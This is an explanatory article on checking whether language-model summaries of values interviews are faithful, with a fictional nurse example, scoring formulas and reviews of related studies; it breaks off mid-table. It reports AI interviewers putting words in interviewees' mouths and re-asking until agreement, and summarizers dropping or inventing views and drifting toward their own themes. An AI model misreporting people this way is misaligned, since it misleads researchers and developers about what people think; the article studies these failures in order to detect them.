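# Faithfulness of language-model summaries of interviews about values

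## What value interviews are and how a summary can misreport them

A value interview is an open-ended conversation, led by a person or an AI system, about what someone cares about and why. It might cover when a nurse may withhold bad news, or how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion. Social scientists use these interviews to learn how people reason about moral and political matters, and some AI developers use them to help decide how their models should behave.

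An AI interviewer can talk to thousands of people in a week, producing more transcripts than anyone can read carefully. A language model therefore summarizes them, and most people who rely on the interviews see only the summaries. A faithful summary reports what the person conveyed, including any reservations, and adds nothing. Readers usually cannot tell from a summary alone whether it is faithful, because inaccurate summaries read just as smoothly as accurate ones.

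### From conversation to summary to use

An AI interviewer works from a guide in which the researcher sets out the topics, core questions and rules of conduct. The model must stay neutral, listen, and ask follow-ups that let the person elaborate without steering her. It then conducts the interview, choosing each follow-up based on what the person has just said. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used this design to interview 571 people in Germany about migration. OpenAI's GPT-4o conducted the typed interviews, and a speech model conducted the spoken ones. The interviews took about ten minutes. The researchers and a language model split the transcripts into separate units of information and counted about 27 per interview, which is a lot to fit into a one-paragraph summary.

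Researchers interview people about their values because a survey score does not show how a person arrived at it. Wuttke and colleagues imagine three people who give the same anti-immigration answer on a scale. The first is thinking about the apartment she could not find. The second wants restriction but speaks warmly of his immigrant colleagues, and has come up with his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third, when the interviewer probes, reveals that she is repeating a family norm she has never thought through. A summary that reduces all three to "favors less immigration" omits what the interview added to the survey.

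Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs interviews like these on a large scale with a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. It introduced the tool with a test on 1,250 professionals, who talked about AI in their work (Anthropic, 2025). Claude first drafts an interview plan, which researchers edit. It then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes. Next, a human researcher works with the tool to analyze the interviews, and the tool uses the plan and transcripts to answer the research questions with illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool groups the transcripts into themes and counts how many people raised each one. The workplace interviews were only partly about values, but at the same time Anthropic opened a public pilot on the "experiences, values and needs" behind people's hopes for AI.

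In the 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that the conversations could help improve Claude's character and training, and it now describes the resulting insights as helping to "shape how we build Claude". The privacy terms allow this use, in wording that depends on the date of the interview. For sessions in December 2025, Anthropic told participants that it would use their responses to "conduct research, improve our models and services, and publish our results", and store them for up to five years. For sessions after March 23, 2026, Anthropic refers more vaguely to "research and improvements" and adds that it may share responses with outside researchers or journalists, consistent with the choices a participant makes during the session. In the supplemental policy that goes with the March notice, Anthropic is more explicit, listing improving its services and conducting research "including model training"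 among the purposes for which it may process interview data. A newer notice covers sessions after September 29, 2026.

Under those terms, raw responses could reach a model directly, but Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team page describes integrating findings into "changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations, and product improvements". Because the analysis stage reduces interviews to findings, a mistake in that stage can end up in a model's behavior.

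*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed training models on a "moral graph" built from interviews, and made the dependence on summaries explicit. GPT-4, now several generations old, interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to a contentious message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they pay attention to when making such choices. If someone answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing lay behind it or request a story from the person's own life.

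Another prompt then condensed the conversation into a "values card" made up of a title, a one-sentence instruction, and a short list of things to attend to. Before showing a new card, the software looked for an existing one with the same meaning. If it found one, it showed the person that card instead and asked how well it fit, so some participants approved a statement that GPT-4 had written from somebody else's interview. The process produced 85 distinct cards.

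To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the character had become wiser. Where most agreed, the graph got an arrow from the first card to the second, and a ranking algorithm picked the leading card for each kind of situation. To train a model, human raters or another language model would score its answers by how well they followed that card, but the paper left this training for later work. In this design, an interviewee's values would reach the model only through the card, so anything the card left out would be lost. 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, though this may be weak evidence that it did.

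Value interviews can also be used to predict what a particular person would decide, but even a perfect summary may not help much with this. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had DeepSeek models interview 46 adults. Each person answered ten core questions, then three to five follow-ups that quoted their own words, and the interviewer wrote a summary at the end. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas that set values against each other, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript, 38.8% with only the summary, and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. For 85% of the wrong predictions that they audited, a second AI model found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's real choice over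 the alternatives. In those cases, the interview had not drawn out the information needed to predict the choice, so no summary could have preserved it.

### Why these transcripts are harder to summarize than news or meetings

In a value interview, the person is often working out what she thinks as she talks. She may start with a slogan and take it back a few answers later, and much of the meaning depends on small words such as "nearly". A news article is easier to summarize because the reporter has already decided what matters and usually put it near the top. A meeting is messier, but it tends to produce decisions and tasks, and the other people who were in the room can object if the minutes are wrong. In a value interview, the only other party may be a model, so there may be no other person who can object if the summary is wrong.

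Klingefjord and colleagues print one of their abortion interviews in full, and it contains most of these difficulties. The participant begins by saying that abortion is murder. Asked for a story from her own life, she recalls a time when she thought she was pregnant, and admits that she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She says she has since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. A summarizer has to decide whether her value is the opening judgment, the change of mind, or both.

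The interviewer's own words cause more problems for a summary. GPT-4, as interviewer, began nearly every reply by paraphrasing the interviewee, sometimes inaccurately. After her story about college, it told her that she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", which she had not said. Later it asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, repeating the question almost word for word. Anyone summarizing the transcript could easily credit her with phrases that GPT-4 supplied and she only accepted.

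The card from this conversation, "Religious Adherence", has ChatGPT help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed to it only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card would not guide conversations with everyone, which seems to conflict with a plan to train a shared model. It then asked again, and she said no. When it asked a third time, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended. The card in the paper omits this condition and lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", although she had named fear and worry.

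One transcript cannot show how common such failures are, and newer models may well do better, but the conditions that produced these failures are ordinary. People revise their answers when questioned. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, many participants began with productivity and, when asked what hope lay behind it, arrived at something like more time with their families. Tiredness probably also makes people more likely to simply agree. Wuttke and colleagues found that typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth turn of the conversation. In a typed interview, the interviewer also cannot hear tone of voice, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own tool, so an indifferent "I suppose" looks the same as a considered one.

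Some evidence also suggests that talking to an AI changes the values themselves, at least for a while. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model's instructions named no values and barred it from recommending anything. The other participants read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. On a standard values questionnaire straight afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal concerns, especially achievement and power, relative to social ones. The shift was small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had almost vanished by the next task.

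Those conversations were about other people's problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to interviews about one's own values. If something similar happens there, a transcript records what a person thought during one quarter of an hour, and a summary can match it exactly but still misdescribe what she thinks the following week. Checking the summary against the transcript would miss this, because it catches only errors that the summarizer introduced.

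### Four errors in one made-up interview

In the fictional interview below, an AI interviewer asks Ana, a nurse, about telling the truth to seriously ill patients. The numbered lines are her answers, with the interviewer's question in italics where an answer makes no sense without it.

1. "Patients deserve the truth."
2. "Well, nearly always."
3. "When my father was dying, I asked his doctor to hide the prognosis from him."
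4. "I would do the same again."
5. "Some of my colleagues tell patients everything. I don't think they're wrong."
6. *Would she call autonomy, the patient's right to decide for herself, her deepest value?* "I suppose."
7. "When the rules run out, I pray, and that decides it."
8. *What should an AI system do in her place?* "A machine? I'm not sure what it should do."

Each line holds one item, meaning one thing that Ana conveyed and that a summary could keep or lose. An item can be a position, a reason, a condition or a doubt. Suppose a language model now condenses the interview into this:

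> Ana puts patient autonomy first and believes in honest, compassionate communication; her father's death taught her balance.

The sentence makes several claims, or statements about Ana that can be checked separately, and the transcript does not support most of them. Line 1 does support "honest", and the sentence as a whole sounds like a description of a thoughtful nurse.

An *omission* is an item that the summary leaves out. The worst one here is prayer, which appears in line 7, the only place where Ana explains how she decides a case that her rules do not cover. Nothing in the summary hints at it. The summary also drops "nearly", the colleagues she refuses to condemn, and her uncertainty about machines, which a developer would presumably want to know about before using her interview to shape a machine. It mentions her father's death but not what she asked the doctor to do. Every summary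 has to leave something out, so omissions alone prove little until someone has decided which items matter.

An *invented position* is a view that the summary gives to the interviewee and the transcript does not support. "Puts patient autonomy first" is one. The interviewer brought up autonomy, and Ana's whole response was "I suppose". One could argue that this is still a yes. It is a weak yes, though, and it sits badly with line 3, where she asked a doctor to keep a dying man from knowing his own prognosis. A faithful version would report that she agreed without much conviction when the interviewer proposed autonomy as her deepest value. "Her father's death taught her balance" has even less behind it. Ana mentions no lesson, and line 4 suggests that the experience left her view where it was. (Omissions lower what researchers call recall, the share of items that a summary keeps, while invented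 positions lower precision, the share of its claims that the transcript supports.)

The word "balance" is also misleading because it suggests that Ana has settled the conflict. Ambivalence means holding two conflicting values or judgments without deciding between them, and a summary *smooths* it by reporting a settled view. Ana thinks patients deserve the truth. She hid it from her father, would hide it again, and does not think that colleagues who hide nothing are wrong. She gets through a particular case by praying, without ranking one value above the other. A more detailed summary could still make this mistake. "Ana believes in telling the truth but makes an exception for family" would keep more of what she conveyed, but it would turn an unresolved conflict into a rule that she never stated.

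*Drift* is a systematic shift of summaries toward the views or habitual themes of the model that writes them. Ana's summary gives grounds to suspect drift, because it replaces a nurse's prayer with autonomy, compassion and balance, the vocabulary of a professional ethics course. But one summary can't establish it, since a summarizer might leave out a prayer once by accident. To find drift, a researcher has to compare many summaries with their transcripts and see whether the errors lean the same way, for instance whether religious reasons disappear more often than secular ones, or whether autonomy keeps appearing for people who barely mentioned it. Accidental errors about individuals tend to cancel out over thousands of interviews, but drift does not, so even a large study can report the model's views or habitual themes as the public's.

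## Deciding what a summary must keep

Nobody can tell how much Ana's summary lost without first deciding what it should have kept. That means writing an item list from the transcript alone, before anyone has seen a summary, because someone who reads a fluent summary first comes to the transcript thinking she already knows what it is about. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* that people hired to check summaries may similarly just endorse a model's verdict if they see it first.

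### Writing the item list

The obvious entries are the person's positions and her reasons for them. Other things are easier to miss, such as how strongly she holds a position, under what conditions, and where it conflicts with something else she said. The list should also record any question she declined or could not answer. Otherwise a summarizer can fill the gap with a guess, and nothing on the list will contradict it. For Ana, the list might look like this:

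| Line | Item | Kind | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients deserve the truth | Position | Vital |
| 2 | "Nearly always", so there are exceptions | Condition | Vital |
| 3 | She asked a doctor to hide her dying father's prognosis from him | Conflict with line 1 | Vital |
| 4 | She would do the same again | Strength | Vital |
| 5 | Colleagues who tell patients everything are not wrong | Position | Okay |
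| 6 | Asked whether autonomy is her deepest value, she said "I suppose" | Strength | Okay |
| 7 | When the rules run out, she prays, and that decides it | Reason | Vital |
| 8 | She is not sure what an AI system should do in her place | Unanswered question | Vital |

Each entry stays close to Ana's words and points to a line. Singh (2026), in *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, gave annotators a useful rule for this: copy the shortest quotation that shows the item. Line 6 also needs the interviewer's question, because the word "autonomy" came from it.

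Ready-made categories can distort a list of what a summary must keep. Min and colleagues built such lists for 25 media interviews, among other documents, using categories based on what human-written summaries usually contain. For interviews, these were background, main arguments, supporting examples, counterarguments and conclusions. GPT-4o then extracted facts from each transcript, and the researchers dropped any that fitted no category. This is sensible for a broadcast interview, but Ana's "I'm not sure what it should do" fits none of the five comfortably, so it could be left off the list before any summary is written.

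Using another summary as the standard is worse. The checker will miss anything that both summaries omit and will accept any mistake in the reference as true. Even clinicians' own notes, a common reference for medical summaries, contain errors. For example, a checker who used the values card from the abortion interview as the reference would not know to look for the "fellow Christians" condition, which the card left out. A reference summary is also unnecessary, because a checker can compare a summary directly with its source, as Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*.

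One person's list is not enough, though. In Singh's thesis, two people separately marked values, tensions between values and points of agreement in six invented group discussions about public safety, then met to settle a final list. Both had marked 28 of the same items. The first coder had marked another 43, of which 37 made the final list, and the second had marked another 13, of which 3 did. The second coder alone would have missed more than half of the final 68 items. Their agreement score before the meeting was only 0.5 out of 1, but much of the disagreement looks like oversight, which a meeting can fix, though one coder may also have persuaded the other.

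### Grading importance

If items aren't graded by importance, a summary that drops Ana's prayer scores the same as one that drops her remark about colleagues. The simplest grading scheme dates from a 2003 evaluation of question-answering systems. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes how assessors mark an item "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is only good to have. A later evaluation, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), includes a score that weights vital items at 1 and okay items at 0.5. Several people can also grade each item separately and pool their ratings, an approach that *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) traces back to 2006.

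*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses a finer scale. A judge model gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. Each rating $r$ is rescaled to $(r-1)/4$, which runs from 0 to 1, and the fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two rescaled ratings. In a value interview, relevance could mean bearing on the research question, and salience could mean how central the item is to the interviewee.

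Relevance and salience can differ. Suppose a developer of medical chatbots rates Ana's prayer 2 for relevance and 5 for salience. If both count equally, its importance is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.625. If only relevance counts, its importance falls to 0.25, and the item that best explains how Ana decides hardly affects the score. The weights determine how much the researcher's priorities count relative to the interviewee's, so the researcher should write down the weights in advance.

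### Scoring a summary

Precision and recall then take a few lines of arithmetic:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims that the transcript supports}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

$$\text{importance-weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i k_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $k_i$ is 1 if the summary keeps the item and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the second formula gives ordinary recall.

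Ana's flawed summary makes four claims: that she puts autonomy first, that she believes in honest communication, that she believes in compassionate communication, and that her father's death taught her balance. The transcript supports only honest communication, so precision is 1/4, or 0.25. The summary keeps one item of eight, for a recall of 0.125. The six vital and two okay items have a total weight of 7, which makes the weighted recall 1/7, or about 0.14. A plainer summary does much better:

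> Ana thinks patients nearly always deserve the truth, but she asked a doctor to hide her dying father's prognosis from him and would do it again. When rules don't settle a question, she decides by prayer. She is not sure what an AI should do in her place.

The transcript supports every claim in this version, which keeps six of the eight items, for a recall of 0.75 and a weighted recall of 0.86. This version is also nearly three times as long, so a fair comparison between summarizers should use summaries of the same length.

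A checker needs both precision and recall because each is easy to maximize alone. A summary consisting only of "Ana believes in honesty" has perfect precision, and a copy of the whole transcript has perfect recall. Jafari and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off when six models wrote long answers to factual questions. On one set of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list, and it had the best recall of the six (44.4%) and the worst precision (28.6%). The models were given no source text, so these percentages don't show how well models summarize.

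Singh compared two ways to check whether a summary is complete: scoring it against a human list and asking a judge model that has no list. The summaries came from three small open models, each with three prompts. Measured against the final human list, the nine combinations had F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.58. (F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.) The judge, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model given the transcript, rated all nine above 4.5 out of 5, and its ranking of them had almost no relation to the ranking by F1. A stronger judge might do better, but anyone relying on these ratings would have missed most of the errors.

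### How far experts agree on what someone values

So far the list contains only what Ana said. Many researchers also want to name the value behind what she said, often using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) and universalism (the welfare of everyone and of nature). Neighboring values have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

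*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts and models can apply this scheme to long interviews. Twelve people in China each talked for two hours about their hopes, anxieties and the social issues facing their families. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently marked the most prominent values in each interview. They chose from 58 narrower values, which the researchers mapped onto Schwartz's ten, and a majority vote decided each person's top three.

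The experts did not agree much. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.389. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The experts therefore disagreed about 61% as much as chance would predict. On the usual reading, which *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) follows, anything below 0.67 is poor. Alpha can be harsh when one answer is rare. In that same paper, raters agreed on 95.57% of their judgments about one chatbot behavior and still had an alpha of only 0.101. With three values out of ten chosen for each person, rarity probably explains only part of the low figure here.

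Four open models then named the top three values for each interview. Kostina and colleagues gave each model four prompts, with the transcript either whole or split into segments. For comparison, they scored each expert against the pooled judgment of the others and called this score the human ceiling.

| | Which values (F1, %) | Their order (RBO, %) | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 | 0.252 |
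| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 37.1 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 34.7 | 0.147 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 50.3 | 30.4 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 24.9 | 17.9 | 0.254 |

When both lists have three values, F1 is the share they have in common, so the ceiling of 58% means that an expert typically matched the others on about 1.7 values out of three. Three of the models came close to that ceiling, but even reaching it would be a modest achievement because it is so low. DeepSeek scored below the 30% expected from picking at random. All four models were much weaker on order, measured by rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list. This is a problem for value summaries because a phrase like "puts autonomy first" is a claim about order. With only twelve interviews, the gaps between the three better models mean little.

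The last column shows how much the answers varied between experts, or between prompts to the same model. Answers from Llama and Qwen3 varied less than the experts' did, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The comparison is loose because rewording a prompt is not much like asking another person. Still, getting the same answer from eight versions of a prompt does not show that experts would agree on it. How much a model's answers varied on each value also correlated only moderately with how much the experts disagreed on it (0.31 to 0.46).

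All four models assigned "security" far more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues allow that the models may have identified something the experts overlooked. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, by Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), makes a bias seem more likely. They had 20 models name the main Schwartz value in 1,000 short Russian texts. The models mislabeled conformity as security in 16.5% of the conformity texts, but security as conformity in only 1.9% of the security texts. When someone in a text followed a rule, the models tended to name the safety that the rule brings. This study used different models and much shorter texts than Kostina's, so the question stays open. People also found the task hard. Two annotators picked the same main value for only 62.4% of the texts, although the selection favored clear examples.

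Kostina and colleagues pooled the answers of three models at a time, and a majority vote raised F1 by 9.5 points over the average single model. DeepSeek's low score lowered that average to about 46, so a typical vote reached about 55.5, slightly below Qwen3 alone. Pooling was more useful for ranking the values. A Borda count, which gives each value points according to its rank, brought RBO to about 41, compared with 37 for Qwen3 and 52 for the experts. Voting cannot remove an error that all the models share, such as the excess of "security".

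Agreement was far higher in another TU Delft bachelor thesis, van der Veek's *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (2026). It used 20 conversations in which an AI asked people to reflect on their values in public-safety decisions. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on which of eight values appeared, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (kappa also corrects for chance). Three small local models agreed with the coders' final list at 0.81 or better. The coders also agreed on how important each value was to the person, at 0.86, but no model agreed with them at more than 0.51. The models agreed more with one another, at 0.59 to 0.70. The coders judged only 38 to 46% of the models' summaries of what each value meant to the participant mostly equivalent to the human ones.

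The high agreement on which values appeared is probably due in large part to the material. The AI host worked from a set of four values, and participants often named values outright. Coders can easily agree that privacy came up when the word is in the transcript, whereas Kostina's experts had to infer values from talk about family and money. Van der Veek's coders were also computer scientists with no special expertise in values. Their instructions are still worth borrowing because they define strength by something a reader can look for, counting a value as "very important" only if it could be a dealbreaker for the decision.

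### When experts disagree about the right summary

One might object that if six experts cannot agree on what a person values, no correct summary exists, and a score against an item list only measures how far a summary departs from the list writer's judgment. The objection has some merit. Malin and colleagues accept that a summary written in fresh words has no single correct form. Kostina and colleagues consider disagreement between ethnographers productive because it exposes each expert's biases. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators read citizens' written reasons for their policy choices and agreed well on the topic but much less on the values. The paper treats this as a reason to model annotators individually instead of forcing one answer on them.

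But these experts and annotators disagreed about interpretation, and most entries on an item list require very little interpretation. One expert might file Ana's prayer under tradition and another under benevolence, but both can see that she said she prays and that the summary leaves it out. Min and colleagues had three annotators judge whether summaries of media interviews contained each listed fact, and their alpha was 0.82. It was 0.64 when they judged whether the sentences in those summaries were accurate. The annotators saw a model's suggested verdict, which probably raised both figures, but both are well above 0.389.

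Checkers still have to use judgment when they grade importance and when they interpret borderline answers like Ana's "I suppose". They can handle both by scoring the summary under each defensible reading. If "I suppose" counts as a real yes, the flawed summary gains a supported claim and a kept item, so its precision rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and its recall from 0.125 to 0.25. The summary is bad on either reading, so checkers don't have to settle what Ana meant. When the verdict does depend on the reading, the summary should quote her "I suppose" and the question that prompted it so that readers can judge.

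## Finding what was left out

An invented position is easier to check than an omission. A reader who doubts that Ana "puts patient autonomy first" can look for support in the transcript, but the summary has no phrase about the missing prayer for her to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, write that an omission leaves "no output span to inspect". A checker therefore has to start from the transcript and the item list.

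Omissions also seem to be common, at least in medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians read 147 AI-written summaries of patient records and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 unsupported statements. The gap was smaller in another review it cites, where 47% of GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits contained omissions and 42% contained unsupported statements.

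### Why models miss what is missing

Language models have trouble noticing missing text, even when finding it requires no judgment. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. A short computer program could do this perfectly. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes. When the researchers instead inserted unrelated lines into the poems, the three models tested found nearly all of them.

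Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of the attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others and so has nothing to work with where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the average score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9% to 83.3%, which supports this explanation. But marking the gaps in a summary requires already knowing what it lacks.

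These models date from early 2025, and current ones may be much better at spotting deleted lines. But interview summaries are harder to check, because a summary rewords everything and is supposed to leave out most of the transcript. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to notice when a summary drops a single item.

Karkehabadi and colleagues used meeting transcripts, which are closer to interviews. They built 80 pairs of summaries in which one version covered a particular fact and the other left it out. Asking a small open model eight times whether a summary had omitted anything gave an AUROC of 0.552. (AUROC is the probability that a checker rates a random flawed summary as more suspect than a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance.)

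Their own method changes the fact in the transcript and measures how much the probability a model assigns to the unchanged summary drops. It should drop if the summary covers the fact. This method scored 0.764 to 0.825, but part of the signal came from wording. When they subtracted the effect of harmless paraphrases, the score of a simpler version fell from 0.71–0.78 to about 0.6. The method also still needs an item list, because someone has to say which fact to test.

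### What gets lost when a model summarizes summaries

Large interview projects often summarize each person's interview and then the whole group's. In *From transcript to insights*, Steijn, van de Loo and colleagues (2025) looked at both stages. Experienced interviewers talked to seven people at a Dutch geothermal company about its safety culture. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered up to 14 set themes. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, summarized each transcript and then merged the seven summaries into one report.

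The researchers checked four of the themes. Of 44 statements in the interviewers' notes, 42 (95%) also appeared in the individual summaries. When they compared the merged report with the interviewers' own report, only 27 of 42 statements (64.3%) overlapped.

The two comparisons use different documents, and the 42 statements in the second may not be the 42 that survived the first, so the difference does not necessarily mean that 15 statements were lost in the merge. Steijn and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower figure. Repeated rounds of interpretation may have moved the model further from the human reading. The interviewers also tended to list practical examples as separate statements, which the model did not, so some of the apparent loss may come from how statements were counted. Neither comparison would reveal something that both the interviewers and the model had missed.

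There is still a general reason to worry about the merging stage, which is that the model doing the merging sees only the summaries. If $Z$ is something that interviewees conveyed, and $I(Z;X)$ measures how much a text $X$ tells a reader about it, then

$$I(Z;\text{merged report}) \le I(Z;\text{summaries}) \le I(Z;\text{transcripts}).$$

This is the data processing inequality from information theory. *ConCise* (2026) uses it to argue against search systems that keep rewriting a running summary, since each rewrite can lose facts that later rewrites can't restore unless the system retrieves them again. The inequality allows for a merge that loses nothing, so experiments are needed to measure the loss. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of model processing distorted information more, although it mostly tested repeated translation, which only loosely resembles summarizing.

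Unusual views are probably most at risk of being left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes life. When models summarized all 1,000 together, every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority opinion than at representing everyone else. Steijn and colleagues likewise warn that models tend to overemphasize repetition and may undervalue rare but meaningful statements.

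Suppose Ana is one of 1,000 nurses, 20 of whom decide hard cases by prayer. All 20 individual summaries could mention it, and the merged report could still say only that nurses value honesty and weigh it against kindness. A developer of a medical chatbot would want to know about those 20, even though a report on 1,000 people can't include everything. Checking the individual summaries would not catch the omission, so the checker also has to compare the merged report with the combined item lists, which show how many interviews contained each item.

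Keeping a record of which interviews support each claim helps, as o1 was instructed to do in the safety-culture study. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), which used health-services interviews, researchers used such listings to return to the original transcripts, because the model's summary statements needed validation. The listings can also hint at omissions. If no claim in the merged report cites Ana's interview, someone should read that interview.

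### Asking a judge model whether anything is missing

A quick way to check thousands of summaries is to give a judge model each transcript and its summary and ask what is wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using the kind of clinical notes an AI system might write from a recorded consultation. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They have released the benchmark, prompts and judgments so others can check the results.

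The researchers needed notes with exactly one known error. They couldn't start from the clinicians' existing notes, because all 98 that they audited differed from their transcripts in at least one way that could matter to care. So a model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, other model calls audited the list, and the researchers used it to repair the clinicians' notes. They then made copies of the repaired notes with one error in each. The final set has 500 pairs of a clean note and a flawed copy. Of the flawed copies, 298 lack a fact and 202 contain an added or altered one. The consultations were simulated or written for research and involved no real patients.

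Removing a fact was difficult. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the researchers' checks. In the others, the fact often remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in eight setups. The setups differed in whether it checked only for unsupported content or also for completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The researchers measured how often it scored the flawed note below the clean version, counting ties as half. Across the eight setups, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

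Those figures overstate how well the judge would do in real use, where it sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. On single notes, the setup that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference small enough to be noise.

Better instructions mostly made the judge flag more notes, including those without omissions. When the researchers told the single-answer yes/no judge to check completeness as well, it flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions instead of 9.6%, but its false alarm rate rose from 8.9% to 31.8%. Combining eight answers barely helped, presumably because the judge tended to miss the same things each time. An automated search for better prompts produced gains that disappeared on new notes. However, explicitly instructing Composo's own judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% while false alarms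 held steady at 12.1%, though that rate is still too high for routine use.

The size of the problem depends on the judge. A Gemini model showed the same gap between added and missing content, but in one setup it caught about 20% of notes with omissions at false-alarm rates of 0.9 to 3.6%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised one setup's score on omission pairs from 0.57 to 0.67. Newer judges may therefore do better than these figures suggest, but someone would have to test them on value interviews before relying on them.

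### Listing the items, then checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with many small ones. One method, a pipeline that lists the facts in the transcript and checks whether each is in the note, flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of clean notes. The other is a single long prompt, written by the automated search, that instructs the judge to follow the same procedure in its reasoning. It flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of clean notes. For omissions that could affect a patient's care, detection rates rose to 39.7% for the pipeline and 58.9% for the prompt.

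One objection is that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, since both start with a model-written list of facts. The researchers reply that a cruder version, which used different prompts and another model to extract the facts, ordered omission pairs about as well (0.801 against 0.786).

The list of facts alone accounted for only about a third of the improvement. On one set of pairs, the ordinary judge scored 0.570, the judge with the list scored 0.634, and the judge that also had to give a separate verdict on each fact scored 0.786. A judge that only has to give an overall score can still do so without checking every fact on the list.

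Adapted to value interviews, the procedure has five steps:

1. **List the items from the transcript alone.** In the clinical pipeline, software enforces this by stopping the run if it finds text from the note in the prompt that produces the list.
2. **Audit and grade the list.** Remove duplicates and anything the transcript does not support, add what is missing, and grade each item's importance using a written rubric.
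3. **Ask one closed question per item.** For example: "Does the summary say that Ana prays when the rules run out, and that this decides the matter?" The checker sees the summary and the items but not the grades, because knowing that an item is vital might make it look harder.
4. **Recheck each "absent".** To change the verdict, the checker must quote the words in the summary that carry the item, and software confirms that those words are really there. In one clinical test this reversed 79 of 299 verdicts, though it did not make the flags on whole notes more accurate, so a project on a tight budget could skip it.
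5. **Flag the summary if any vital item is absent.** Report the item and its transcript line, so that a person can quickly confirm the problem.

Here are the results for both of Ana's summaries, the flawed one and the plainer one:

| Line | Item | Importance | Flawed summary | Plainer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients deserve the truth | Vital | Present | Present |
| 2 | "Nearly always" | Vital | Absent | Present |
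| 3 | She asked a doctor to hide her father's prognosis | Vital | Absent | Present |
| 4 | She would do the same again | Vital | Absent | Present |
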